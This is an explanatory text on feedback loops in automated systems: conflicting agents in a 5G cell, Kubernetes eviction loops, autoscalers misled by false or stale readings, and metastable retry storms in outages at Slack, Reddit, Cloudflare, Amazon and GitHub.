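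Klein and colleagues' remedy was to give some programs false information. If only one in ten programs on the busier server learned that that server was busier, six would move, and the split would become 54 to 46. The false reports reduce the group's gain without changing any program's rule.

### Two agents on one radio cell

The O-RAN standard lets a mobile operator run control software from several vendors on one radio network. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, put two autonomous agents in charge of one 5G cell and examined whether they would destabilize it. The experiment used real network software and a simulated radio.

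The cell divided its radio capacity into 51 resource blocks and served two slices, which are virtual networks with their own quotas of blocks. One slice carried traffic that should arrive within 18 milliseconds, and the other was supposed to receive at least 8 megabits a second. When a slice missed its target, a service agent added two blocks to the slice's quota. An energy agent lowered the cap on total blocks by two when the cell used less than 72 percent of the permitted capacity, and raised the cap when use exceeded 92 percent. Both agents acted every five seconds, and neither had any information about the other.

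The two agents' aims conflict because the service agent creates spare capacity to keep delays short, and the energy agent removes it. When the cap falls, delays rise and the service agent requests more capacity. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang gave both agents simple fixed rules so that they could attribute any instability to the interaction and not to a complicated decision process.

The theoretical result uses the slope-product condition. Each agent's best response falls as the other's setting rises, so both slopes are negative and their product is positive. If the product exceeds one and both agents act on information at least one control period old, the theorem predicts a limit cycle, a repeating swing that never dies out. The swing should be at least the step size multiplied by the delay, counted in control periods and rounded up. With steps of two blocks and a delay of about seven seconds,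 which rounds up to two control periods, the swing should be at least four blocks.

The proof is only a sketch, and one part is doubtful. The argument is that the system has finitely many states, so it must eventually repeat itself, and that it cannot stay at an unstable equilibrium. But it could still come to rest at one of the limits, as the two energy savers do at half speed.

To stop the conflict, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang added an arbiter called AURA. Agents submit proposals to it instead of changing the network directly, and it admits only those that pass three checks. First, the quotas must add up to no more than the cap, and the low-delay slice must keep its guaranteed minimum. Second, the same setting must not have been changed in the past eight seconds, a minimum dwell time slightly longer than the delay in the loop. Third, the change must be at least one block. If proposals conflict,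 restoring a missed service target takes priority over throughput, and throughput takes priority over saving energy. The arbiter needs no information about how an agent reaches its decisions.

Because of the dwell time, each admitted change reflects the previous change to the same setting. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that every admitted change then improves the most important unmet goal without harming a more important one. They also argue that with finitely many settings the process must end, though they do not claim that it ends at the best settings.

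Each of four arrangements ran five times, for six minutes at a time, with two surges in traffic. The table gives the average movement of the cap after the first 40 seconds and how often each slice missed its target.

| Arrangement | Movement of the cap, in blocks | Low-delay slice misses target | Other slice misses target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings, no agents | 0 | 82.8% | 0.6% |
| Service agent only | 0 | 81.7% | 55.0% |
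| Both agents, no arbiter | 8.4 | 84.5% | 40.2% |
| Both agents with the arbiter | 0.4 | 92.9% | 0.3% |

The arbiter clearly reduced the cap's movement and protected the second slice, but the evidence that the agents' interaction caused the trouble is weaker than the paper suggests. The service agent cannot control the cap, so the cap could not have moved when that agent ran alone, and no test ran the energy agent alone. The energy agent might have moved the cap nearly as much just by responding to the surges. The second slice also fared worse with one agent than with two, so combining them did not cause its shortage.

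The experiment also did not establish a lasting cycle. During the second surge and the minute after it, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs, so only one run reached the predicted four. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang did not report the slopes for their cell either, so it is unclear whether the product of the slopes exceeded one.

The low-delay slice missed its target most often under the arbiter. Much of the delay came from the simulated radio, which was slow even with no agents running. But a control run with AURA's final settings and no agents did somewhat better, at 87 percent. The arbiter rejected 548 proposals, 537 because they would have made the quotas exceed the cap and only 11 because they violated the dwell time on which the convergence argument depends.

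Hashemi Natanzi and Tang left tests with other step sizes and delays, more agents, and real radio conditions to later work. They also had not tried agents that learn or use a language model, although they designed the arbiter with such agents in mind.

### The Kubernetes eviction loop

Kubernetes users have reported a conflict that does not depend on slopes. Kubernetes runs copies of a program in units called pods. The deployment controller replaces missing pods, and the scheduler decides where to place them. Some operators also run a third controller, the descheduler, which evicts pods whose placement no longer fits the operator's rules so that the scheduler can find them a better place.

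*Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which an operator ran ten pods on five machines. Some were on-demand machines, which the operator could keep as long as necessary, and others were spot machines, which are cheaper but which the provider can take back. The operator asked Kubernetes to spread the pods evenly across the machines and across the two types, with a difference of at most one pod in each case. The operator also set a rule to prefer on-demand machines.

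No placement satisfies both spreading rules. Five machines cannot be split evenly between two types, so putting five pods on each type would leave some machine with at least two more pods than another. The operator had marked the rules as preferences, so the scheduler placed the pods as well as it could. But the operator had configured the descheduler to enforce the same rules strictly. The descheduler evicted pods that broke the rules, the deployment controller created replacements, and the scheduler placed them where they broke the rules again, so the cycle repeated endlessly.

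Each controller did what its configuration required. A lower gain or a longer cooldown would have made the evictions less frequent but would not have ended them, because there was no state in which all three controllers could stop.

A simpler loop needs only one machine and one pod. An operator marks the machine as unsuitable for ordinary pods, but a program's configuration assigns its pod to that machine. Kubernetes repeatedly evicts the pod and recreates it there.

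Kivi is a tool that looks for such loops before an operator applies a configuration. Ordinary tests can miss them because the controllers run independently, and a failure may appear only when they act in a particular order. Kivi therefore builds a simplified model of the cluster, with six common controllers and events such as machine failures and maintenance. It passes the model to SPIN, a program that works through the possible orders of events. If eviction and re-creation alternate three times in a row, Kivi reports an oscillation and lists the steps that led to it. It can also report too few pods, uneven placement and pods that never start.

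The number of possible orders grows extremely fast with the size of the cluster. Liu and colleagues assumed that if a configuration can fail, it will usually fail in a small cluster, so Kivi starts with the smallest meaningful size and works up. None of the cases they tested needed more than three machines and six pods to fail. The eviction loop was reported on five machines but also appears on three. Kivi checked most configurations in less than 100 seconds and all within 25 minutes, whereas checking larger clusters directly took more than 10,000 seconds at 50 machines or fewer.

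Liu and colleagues collected 16 real failures from engineers' reports, conference talks and Kubernetes' documentation, and tested Kivi on eight of them. They reproduced seven of the eight in a working Kubernetes cluster; the eighth involved an operating system crash, which was hard to imitate. Kivi found the fault in all eight cases and reported none in corrected versions of the same configurations. For the four reproduced cases without random events, including the eviction loop, its predicted sequence of actions matched the cluster's logs completely.

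The tests also exposed two defects in the descheduler itself. It checked spreading rules one at a time, so it did not detect that two of them were incompatible and kept evicting pods needlessly. Kubernetes' maintainers confirmed this defect. The descheduler also counted full machines as available, which led it to evict pods that could not be placed anywhere better.

Eight cases are a small sample, and Liu and colleagues also used them to decide how large a cluster Kivi should check. In the final version, published in 2024, they acknowledged that Kivi could miss failures that occur only at a larger scale. Kivi also cannot find conflicts involving controllers that its model leaves out, such as the internal AWS controllers whose interaction caused the October 2025 outage.

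## What happens when a controller acts on false information?

A controller that acts on false information can damage a healthy service, and the damage may then look like further evidence for the same action. This is another case of runaway adaptation, but one controller is enough to cause it, whereas the energy savers example involved two. Even an accurate reading becomes false information when it no longer means what the controller's designers assumed.

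### A fleet that shrinks when it is overloaded

Suppose a website runs on 100 single-core servers and receives 4,000 requests a second, each using 10 milliseconds of processor time. An autoscaler is set to keep the processors 40 percent busy. The site needs exactly 100 servers, because each then handles 40 requests a second, which takes 400 milliseconds of processor time.

Each server also has 100 worker threads. A request occupies one thread from start to finish, including while it waits for a backend such as a database. Now a network fault slows the backend, so that every request holds its thread for 4 seconds. A server would need 160 threads to keep up with 40 requests a second. With 100, it completes only 25 requests a second, and its processor is 25 percent busy. The other requests wait in a queue or fail.

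The autoscaler measures only processor use, so it multiplies the number of servers by 25/40 and rounds up.

| Servers | Processor use | Requests completed per second | Next order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 2,500 | 63 |
| 63 | 25% | 1,575 | 40 |
| 40 | 25% | 1,000 | 25 |
| 25 | 25% | 625 | 16 |

Normally, removing servers makes the remaining ones busier, and that tells the autoscaler when to stop. Here the remaining servers have no free threads, so they can't take on any more work. If w is the number of threads on a server, c the processor time per request and T the time a request holds its thread, then the processor use of a full server is

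$$u = \frac{wc}{T} = \frac{100 \times 0.01}{4} = 0.25$$

This formula does not include the number of servers. Processor use is 25 percent in any fleet of up to 160 servers, the number the service now needs, and lower in a larger fleet, so it never reaches 40 percent. The autoscaler therefore keeps removing servers until it reaches its operator's minimum or, if there is none, until rounding up stops it at two servers. A lower gain would only slow the decline.

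If overload, rather than a network fault, had slowed the backend, the shrinking fleet would send it fewer requests, which might let it recover. The processors would then become busy, the autoscaler would add servers, and the overload could return, causing the system to oscillate.

Processor use is an easily measured proxy for whether the service has enough capacity. A second measurement would have revealed that processor use no longer reflected this. If the autoscaler also aimed to keep 60 percent of threads busy, and followed whichever measurement called for more servers, it would increase the fleet to 167 servers and then to 267, and the service would complete all 4,000 requests. This check would seldom block a justified reduction, because threads are also idle on a quiet night. A chat service might be an exception, since silent connections can occupy its threads all night.

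### Slack's idle processors

The messaging company Slack used both measurements, and they conflicted on 4 January 2021, the first working day of the year. Slack (2021) reported that traffic had overloaded part of the network that its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), ran for it. Slack's web servers spent more time waiting for their backends, so their processor use fell and the autoscaler shut some of them down. The same network fault had disabled Slack's monitoring dashboards, so engineers had logged in to individual servers to look for the cause. Many lost their connections when the autoscaler shut down the servers they were investigating.

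As the measured number of busy threads rose, the autoscaler soon reversed the reduction and tried to add 1,200 servers between 7:01 and 7:15 a.m. Slack did need more servers than usual while the network was slow, but the service that prepares new ones depended on the same network. That service hit a limit on open files and an AWS quota, and left many of the new servers unfinished.

The unfinished servers still counted towards the fleet's maximum size, which Slack had set at several times its normal peak. They pushed the fleet to that limit, and engineers had to remove them during a shortage of working servers that lasted until 9:15. A maximum size is a sensible check against runaway growth, but this one blocked legitimate growth because it counted servers that did no work.

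Another safeguard, the "panic mode" in Slack's load balancers, worked better. The network fault made many healthy servers fail the load balancers' health checks. When many servers fail at the same time, panic mode sends requests to all servers, because a fault in the network or in the test itself is often more likely than hundreds of separate breakdowns. Some requests then go to servers that really are broken, but Slack's software could retry those requests.

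### Restarts that cause more restarts

Slack's false reading lasted only a few minutes. Microsoft's Azure cloud had a longer runaway failure on 29 September 2026, in a service that supplied account information to its AI products in Sweden. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) explains that a software deployment had cleared several caches, which raised traffic to the service to about 20 times its normal level. The servers ran out of network connections and could not reach their database. They then failed a health check that required a database connection, so an automatic process restarted them. That left fewer servers to handle the same traffic, so more of them ran out of connections and failed the check.

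Engineers confirmed after almost four hours that the database itself was healthy. Adding servers and processing power had little effect. At 15:40 they changed the health check so it no longer depended on a remote connection, and by 15:58 the service had recovered. But a server that has lost its own connection to the database can now pass the check and keep receiving requests it can't answer, so another measurement has to detect that case.

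A proxy can also become unreliable when people change the system around it. Google describes a storage cluster whose engineers had left the first of each machine's 12 disks unused to reduce delays. A year later, an automatic process treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine had no storage configured, and wiped all the data in the cluster. Google had other live copies. Checking the other 11 disks would have prevented the loss, but the process would then also have skipped machines that held only old, unwanted data, and someone would have had to release those by hand.

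### Reddit's outdated registry

A reading can also be false because it is out of date. In August 2016, Reddit was moving its servers to a newer part of AWS's network. A small program on each server listed that server in a registry, and the autoscaler treated any server missing from the registry as unhealthy. The last step was to replace the registry.

A Reddit engineer described what followed in a talk that InfoQ published in 2017. The team started a new registry, switched off the autoscaler and began redirecting the servers from the old registry to the new one. They were about a third of the way through when Puppet, a tool that keeps software in its configured state, ran its half-hourly check and restarted the autoscaler. The autoscaler was still reading the old registry, which no longer listed the redirected servers, so it terminated them.

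The autoscaler then ordered replacements, which solved the problem for the web servers. But it also managed Reddit's cache servers, which keep frequently used data in memory, and their replacements started empty. Requests that the caches would normally have answered went to the databases and overloaded them. The Register (2016) reported that Reddit was down for over an hour and did not run normally until three hours after the outage began.

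Checking the age of the data would probably not have helped Reddit, because two thirds of the servers were still reporting to the old registry and the registry as a whole looked current. The entries for the other third had lapsed, just as they would have if those servers had died. Comparing the registry with the load balancers' utilization figures was more promising. The autoscaler already received these figures, and they could have shown that the missing web servers were still handling requests. This check might occasionally keep a faulty server running because it still answers requests, and it would not have helped the cache servers unless Reddit had a similar measurement for them.

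Reddit's engineers decided that their next autoscaler would not act on a large number of servers at once, and would check whether the service on each machine was working, not just whether the machine existed. But if a third of the servers really do fail, this limit leaves the repair to people when they most need help. One way around this is to let the autoscaler add replacements freely but restrict terminations. In 2016 that would have cost Reddit some extra server rent for an hour or so, and the caches would have kept their data.

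The engineer also mentioned a much easier precaution, putting an exit command at the top of the autoscaler's script before the move. Puppet could then have restarted the autoscaler without any effect.

### Missing exemptions at GitHub

When data is missing, a controller still relies on some assumption, and its designers may not have noticed which one they built in. On 2 February 2026, GitHub, where programmers store and test software, lost the virtual machines that run its customers' automated jobs. GitHub (2026) attributed the outage to a loss of telemetry (monitoring data) that caused its computing provider to apply security policies to the wrong storage accounts.

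The provider was Microsoft, and the February entry in its *Azure status history* (2026) describes the controller responsible, a periodic job that blocked anonymous access to storage accounts unless they had a reason to allow it. The controller mistakenly blocked access to some accounts that did have a reason. These held small programs that virtual machines download when they start, and Microsoft had deliberately made them readable without a login. New virtual machines could not fetch the programs, and GitHub's jobs timed out waiting for machines.

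Microsoft had set the job to proceed region by region, but a defect in the health assessment let the error spread quickly to many regions. GitHub usually moves work to a healthy region when one fails. Its technology chief, Vladimir Fedorov, explained that this did not help because the policies affected all regions. Microsoft's monitoring detected failures after 26 minutes, but engineers did not find and disable the job until 21:18, more than three hours after it started. By GitHub's count, the incident lasted 5 hours and 53 minutes, about two hours less than the outage that summer described in GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*. When the accounts reopened, the backlog of blocked work overloaded another Azure service until the next morning.

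The two companies describe the cause differently. Fedorov wrote of a "telemetry gap", while Microsoft attributed the failure in its review to a data synchronization problem in the logic that selected the accounts. Both descriptions could mean that the job lacked current information about which accounts were exceptions, but neither company specified what was missing. The failure may therefore be partly a case of stale information, like Reddit's registry.

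Either way, the job treated the absence of a recorded exception as permission to act. It could instead have left accounts alone whenever the list of exceptions was incomplete, or checked whether anonymous readers were using the account. Thousands of machines downloading the same files would have been a clear warning. But doing nothing is not always safe for a security controller. If Microsoft had exposed private data by mistake and strangers were copying it, the account would also have had many anonymous readers, and the check would have kept it open when the job was meant to close it.

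### When zero means "unknown"

A simpler case of missing data caused a Google outage in December 2020. SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* quotes the company's explanation. Two months earlier, Google had begun moving the service that identifies its users to a new system for allocating computing resources, but parts of the old system remained and reported the service's usage as zero. After a grace period expired, automation reduced the service's quota to match. The service could then no longer update its account data, and for security reasons it rejects requests when that data is out of date. Gmail, YouTube and most other Google products that require a login failed for 47 minutes.

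Google already had checks against unintended quota changes, but they did not cover a report of zero load for a single service. A check for blank values would not have caught it either, because zero is a valid number. The report was implausible because the service had handled enormous traffic the day before. The automation could have compared the report with another source, such as a count of incoming requests. If Google had really retired the service, this precaution would have delayed the return of its resources, doing little harm.

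Kubernetes has a more general solution. When its autoscaler lacks processor readings for some copies of a program, it assumes they are busy when deciding whether to remove copies, and idle when deciding whether to add them. Missing data can therefore make it add or remove too few copies, but not too many. During a real surge in demand, however, copies too overloaded to report count as idle, so the autoscaler adds too few.

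### How an empty value selected every address

On 20 February 2026, a cleanup job at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic, began deleting addresses its customers were using. These customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, known as prefixes, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic to those prefixes. If Cloudflare withdraws a prefix, nobody can reach the services that use it.

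Cloudflare's staff had been removing prefixes by hand when customers asked them to. Cloudflare introduced an automated job to do this, as part of a programme to make the network more reliable by replacing risky manual work (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). At regular intervals, the job was supposed to request a list of prefixes awaiting deletion and delete them. Its request included the filter "pending_delete" but gave it no value. The server applied the filter only if the value was not empty, so it returned every customer-owned prefix, and the job began to delete them all.

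The job worked through the list for 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes, and at that rate it would have finished the rest in another two and a half hours. Many customers could restore their own prefixes through Cloudflare's website. But for about 300 prefixes, the job had also removed the settings that connect an address to a Cloudflare product, and engineers did not finish restoring those until 23:03, about five hours after the first withdrawal. Laravel, a software company, tried to restore its own prefixes but found them locked. It counted about 3 hours and 15 minutes of disruption (Laravel, 2026). *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes the failure.

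Cloudflare had successfully tested the steps a customer would follow to remove a prefix, but not what happened when the job acted on its own. Its test data was also not realistic enough to reveal the error.

The server could have rejected any filter with no value, which would have been the easiest check to add. Tuber and Trumic plan to standardize such requests so that software can recognize a malformed one. Rejecting empty values would block a legitimate action only if some older program relied on them to mean "everything". The job could also have looked up each prefix just before deleting it, to confirm that the customer had asked for its removal. That would have caught this error and many others with the same effect, but it would also have stopped deletions the customer hadn't requested, such as those made because the customer had stopped paying.

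Cloudflare also plans a circuit breaker, which will halt changes when prefixes disappear too quickly or in too many places. It doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the particular bug, but it could also block Cloudflare from withdrawing many prefixes at once in an emergency. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on GitHub CTO’s post on availability* (2026) warns that a circuit breaker can itself cause an incident if it opens when it shouldn't, and argues for also giving engineers more manual controls.

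Google reached a similar compromise after a similar accident. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes an engineer who tried to send one rack of machines to have their disks erased. A faulty query instead selected all the machines in the network that stores copies of popular content close to users, and the cleanup took two days. Google's automation must now get approval from a central service before it disrupts machines. An engineer with a good reason to exceed the service's limits, such as an urgent security patch, can override them, but the override expires automatically.

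## Why can automatic recovery keep a failure going?

Automatic recovery can keep a failure going because retries, restarts and repairs use the same capacity as ordinary work. When a service is short of capacity, this extra load makes more requests fail, and each failure prompts more recovery work. The service can then stay down for hours after the original problem has ended, even with healthy machines and normal demand.

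Engineers had long known such failures by names like "retry storm" and "death spiral". *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gave them a common name, metastable failures, and a common description based on three states. In the stable state, load is low enough for the service to recover from a temporary overload on its own. In the vulnerable state, the service handles its load without trouble, but a temporary overload can push it into the metastable failure state, where it stays overloaded and completes almost no useful work. The trigger is the event that causes the temporary overload, and the sustaining effect is the feedback loop that keeps the service overloaded after the trigger is gone.

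Companies choose to run services in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90 percent of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times what it can handle.

### A two-second stall that never ends

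Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second, including retries, and receives 700 new requests a second. If a caller's software gets no answer within one second, it resends the request, up to three times. The servers process requests in order of arrival and can't detect when a caller has stopped waiting, so abandoned requests use as much capacity as live ones.

If the servers stall for 0.9 seconds, 630 attempts queue up, and the servers process them before any caller gives up. But after a two-second stall, the queue holds 2,100 attempts, 700 of them retries, and a new attempt waits more than two seconds. By the time the servers reach any attempt, its caller has given up on it and sent another. Within four seconds of the start of the stall, every request produces four attempts, and the load reaches 2,800 attempts a second.

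| Stage | New requests per second | Attempts per second | Answered in time per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stall | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| After the stall | 700 | 2,800 | 0 |
| Demand falls | 500 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Demand falls further | 300 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Demand falls below 250 | 240 | 960 | 0 until the queue clears |
| Queue clears, demand returns | 700 | 700 | 700 |

The servers work at full speed throughout, but only on attempts that nobody is waiting for. They can catch up only when fewer than 1,000 attempts arrive each second. As long as every attempt fails, each request produces four attempts, so demand has to fall below 250 requests a second (1,000/4), even though the service ran well at 700 before the stall.

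Even then, recovery can be slow. A queue with no limit grows by 1,800 attempts a second and holds about a million after ten minutes. At a demand of 240 it shrinks by only 40 a second, so it would take more than seven hours to clear. Engineers often restart the servers instead, which empties the queue at once.

The retries do lasting damage only because the servers waste capacity on them. If the servers could discard abandoned attempts without using any capacity, they could answer up to 1,000 live requests a second. That is more than the 700 arriving, so the service would recover even if demand did not fall.

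Huang and colleagues proved a more general version of the limit. Let C be a service's normal capacity, w_L the largest factor by which the feedback loop can multiply its load, and w_C the largest factor by which the loop can divide its capacity. The service always recovers once the trigger has gone if its normal load is below

$$C_{\text{stable}} = \frac{C}{w_L \, w_C}$$

In the example, w_L is 4 and w_C is 1, which gives a limit of 250 requests a second. The theorem guarantees safety below this limit, but a service above it will not necessarily fail. At 700 requests a second, the service survived the shorter stall.

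### Why the loop counts as the root cause

Bronson and colleagues consider the feedback loop, rather than the trigger, to be the root cause of a metastable failure. A network fault, a slow disk or a faulty update could each have stalled the servers for two seconds and led to the same failure. Repairing only the network leaves the service exposed to the other two triggers, while removing the loop protects it against all three and against triggers that nobody has thought of.

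Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, agreed with this in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, but objected that the paper overstated how new the idea was, since control engineers and operations researchers already knew of such failures. He also explained how well-run companies can make their services more vulnerable without noticing. A team that judges its work by the daily error rate will see that rate improve when it adds retries. Suppose that in the service above, one attempt in 100 fails at random on an ordinary day.

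| Retries allowed | Requests that fail on an ordinary day | Extra load on an ordinary day | Demand below which the service always recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | None | 1,000 per second |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 500 per second |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 250 per second |

Three retries almost eliminate everyday errors and add very little overhead, so the team has good reason to add them. The effect shown in the last column does not appear in daily measurements until a trigger occurs.

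Engineers who misjudge the cause of one failure can also make the next one worse. After an outage in April 2013, Spotify's engineers added detailed logging of failed requests to understand the retries. When a surge caused failures again in June, the logging made each retry use more resources. In 2014, servers in Amazon's SimpleDB database overloaded a locking service by repeatedly checking that they still belonged to the system. After several failed checks, the servers gave up and stopped serving data, so Amazon's engineers decided that servers should keep retrying. Huang and colleagues point out that unlimited retries can strengthen the loop between overload and retries. They also note that a similar failure hit DynamoDB, another Amazon database, about a year later, but they do not show that the earlier decision caused it.

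A metastable failure cannot begin without an overload, and the feedback loop takes time to build up, so engineers can prevent the failure by quickly removing whatever triggered the overload, such as a faulty update or a network fault. Once the loop sustains itself, removing the trigger no longer brings the service back.

### Evidence from incident reports and experiments

Bronson and colleagues drew on simplified versions of failures at Facebook, so it was unclear whether other companies had the same problem. Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures. AWS, Google and Microsoft's Azure had four each, and the other nine came from smaller companies, open-source projects, IBM and Facebook.

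Retries helped sustain 12 of the 21 failures. Mistakes by engineers and undiscovered bugs accounted for about 45 percent of the triggers, and about 35 percent of the incidents involved a surge in load. Nearly half of the incidents had more than one trigger. Of the 18 failures with a known duration, the shortest lasted about ten minutes and the longest, at IBM, more than three days. Seven lasted between four and ten hours. In over half the cases, engineers restored the service by load shedding, which means turning away part of the traffic.

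Company reports often omit the details needed to identify a sustaining effect, so Huang and colleagues had to use their judgement and marked several cases as only plausible. In one case, a database cluster using only 10 to 30 percent of its capacity recovered by itself once the trigger was gone, so by their own definition it was never in a metastable state. They were also looking for examples, so the 21 cases are better evidence of how these failures work than of how common they are.

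The experiments are stronger evidence for the mechanism. Huang and colleagues ran the MongoDB database on three servers, with callers that waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. As a trigger, they temporarily took away most of the main server's processing power.

| Processing power removed | Duration | Normal load per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
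| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that failed, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second and successful requests fell to about 600. The database got its processing power back after ten seconds but had not recovered when the test ended several minutes later. Huang and colleagues did not report repeated runs, so the exact boundary is uncertain. But the results show that a small difference can separate a brief slowdown from a lasting outage, and that spare capacity affects the outcome.

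Twitter had a metastable failure in which the service lost capacity, rather than one in which the load multiplied. During a test at peak load, requests queued up and filled the servers' memory. The servers then spent more time on garbage collection, the automatic recovery of memory that a program no longer needs. This slowed the requests, so the queue grew longer. Operators cut the load to more than 20 percent below a level the service had handled well earlier, but the success rate kept falling. It stopped falling only after they shed enough load, and it stayed below Twitter's target until they restarted the service. Huang and colleagues reproduced the loop in a small Java program and found that giving the program more memory made it less vulnerable.

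### Repairs that do more harm than the fault

Guo, McDirmid and colleagues (2013) describe in *Failure Recovery* how automatic repair in cloud services can copy a small failure from machine to machine until the whole service is down. They borrow a rule from medicine, that recovery should first do no harm. Under this rule, a controller should consider the state of the whole system before it repairs one part, and begin only when it is safe to do so.

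An earlier example comes from the telephone network. In January 1990, an AT&T long-distance switch in New York detected a minor fault and, as was normal, stopped taking new calls for a few seconds while it reset itself. According to AT&T's technical account, when the switch started sending calls again, its neighbours updated their records to show that it was back. But AT&T had recently installed software with a flaw: if a second call message arrived within about a hundredth of a second of the first, it damaged the neighbour's data, and the neighbour reset itself too. When that switch came back, its own messages could make other switches reset in the same way.

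The resets spread through all 114 switches and blocked more than 50 million calls in nine hours, although the original fault had lasted only seconds. The network settled only after the switches were exchanging fewer messages. This outage was a precursor of the failures that Bronson and colleagues described, not a typical case, because the loop depended on a software bug. Correcting one piece of code removed the loop, whereas the failures at Spotify and Twitter had no single faulty line to correct.

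Facebook's outage on 23 September 2010 combined a harmful repair with the kind of false reading that misled Reddit's autoscaler. Robert Johnson, then a director of engineering at Facebook, described it the same day in *More Details on Today's Outage*. Facebook's servers cached configuration values and, when they found an invalid one, fetched a fresh copy from a database. This works when the cached copy is wrong and the database is right. That day, however, an engineer changed the database copy to a value that the servers treated as invalid. Every server tried to repair its cache at once, overwhelming the databases with hundreds of thousands of queries a second.

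Engineers corrected the value, but the queries continued. When a query failed, the server treated the error as another invalid value and deleted the cached copy, which led to more queries. Facebook had to take down the whole site to stop all traffic to the databases, and then let people back gradually. The outage lasted about two and a half hours. Facebook switched off the repair system afterwards, so it lost automatic correction of the smaller cache errors the system was built to fix.

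### Amazon's re-mirroring storm

Amazon's failure in April 2011 began with a repair that is sensible for one disk but became harmful when thousands attempted it. Amazon's Elastic Block Store provides virtual disks, called volumes, and keeps copies of each on different machines. If a machine loses contact with the one holding the other copy, it assumes that copy is gone and looks for free space elsewhere to make a new one, which Amazon calls re-mirroring. Until the new copy exists, the machine blocks access to the data so that the copies can't become inconsistent. The whole process normally takes milliseconds.

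Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011) describes an outage that began early on 21 April, when engineers upgrading the network mistakenly moved traffic to a secondary network with far too little capacity. Many machines lost contact at the same moment with the machines holding copies of their data. The engineers soon restored the network, but a large number of machines were already searching for space to make new copies. They used up the free space, and the machines that had found none kept searching. About 13 percent of the storage volumes in the affected data-centre zone became stuck.

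The trouble then spread to customers in other zones because the zones shared a control system that accepted requests to create new volumes. Requests for the damaged zone waited a long time before timing out, and they gradually occupied all the control system's threads, so it could not serve the other zones. Amazon's engineers had to disconnect the damaged cluster from the control system. They also found a way to stop the machines from searching for space when there was none.

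Stopping the search ended the storm but did not free the stuck volumes, which still needed space for new copies. Amazon had to add storage hardware, and it could not recover 0.07 percent of the zone's volumes in a consistent state. The survey by Huang and colleagues puts the failure's duration at 66.7 hours. The feedback loop explains why the failure spread and was hard to repair, but a shortage of disk space accounts for part of how long it lasted.

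Guo and colleagues' rule would have helped here. Most of the missing copies still existed on machines that were temporarily unreachable. A controller that monitored the whole cluster could have treated so many simultaneous losses as a likely network fault, as Slack's panic mode does, and waited. But waiting is risky when disks really have failed, because a customer's data then depends on a single copy for longer.

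### GitHub on 17 August 2026

GitHub's outage of 17 August 2026 began when an autoscaler failed to add capacity. According to the incident report (GitHub, 2026), traffic had reached a new peak at the company's data centre in the central United States. Many of GitHub's services run beside a sidecar, a helper program that handles their network traffic. One sidecar reached the maximum number of requests it could handle at once, but the autoscaler did not respond because its policy took account of the service but not of its sidecar.

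The overload spread, and four load-balancing machines ran out of network connections. Many services relied on those machines to verify users' identities, so they all began to fail. At the peak, about 20 percent of web requests and half of some downloads returned errors. Software that retried too readily added to the load. When engineers paused the load-balancing program on all four machines at the same time, most services recovered almost immediately.

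The service that issues access tokens for Copilot, GitHub's AI programming assistant, did not. Slow replies from one internal address had triggered an undiscovered bug in Visual Studio Code, the editor in which many programmers use Copilot. The bug could turn one failed token request into many more. Traffic to the token service, usually 7,000 to 9,000 requests a second, rose to between 70,000 and 100,000.

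Surfing Complexity's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* points out that two separate retry mechanisms, one inside GitHub and one in the editor, made a GitHub outage worse, although engineers add retries to make services more reliable. Nobody could fix the editor on millions of users' computers during the outage, so GitHub's engineers reduced retries on their own side, blocked token requests at the load balancers, and then let traffic back in gradually, one site at a time. The token service recovered fully at 21:02, almost four and a half hours after most other services.

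This part of the outage fits the description of a metastable failure well. The original overload had ended, but the extra traffic continued, and the service recovered only after engineers interrupted the loop. GitHub did not publish the token service's capacity, so outsiders cannot calculate how far demand would have had to fall for the service to recover on its own.

GitHub's technology chief, Vladimir Fedorov, wrote that the outage was a failure of capacity and that no code or configuration change had caused it. The incident report attributes the outage to a misconfigured policy and a bug. Both accounts can be true, because the policy and the bug were already there and did no visible harm until traffic reached a new peak. Engineers would therefore have found no recent change to undo.

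Eleven days earlier, GitHub had a smaller loop of the same kind. According to GitHub's availability report for August, a routine update briefly reduced the capacity of the service that starts customers' automated jobs, and the remaining servers became overloaded. As the service recovered, some of the machines that run the jobs received jobs that were no longer valid. These machines kept retrying the invalid jobs instead of taking new work, so the backlog grew. The incident lasted almost 11 hours.

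### Predicting the next failure

Bronson and colleagues asked whether engineers could predict metastable failures instead of explaining them afterward. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes tools for doing this that AWS has tried on several of its services. An engineer writes a short description of a service, including its queues, timeouts and retries. A mathematical model then checks thousands of possible settings, taking seconds for each. A more detailed simulation tests the settings that look dangerous, and an emulator runs the worst of them on real cloud machines. Finally, the engineer stress-tests the service itself.

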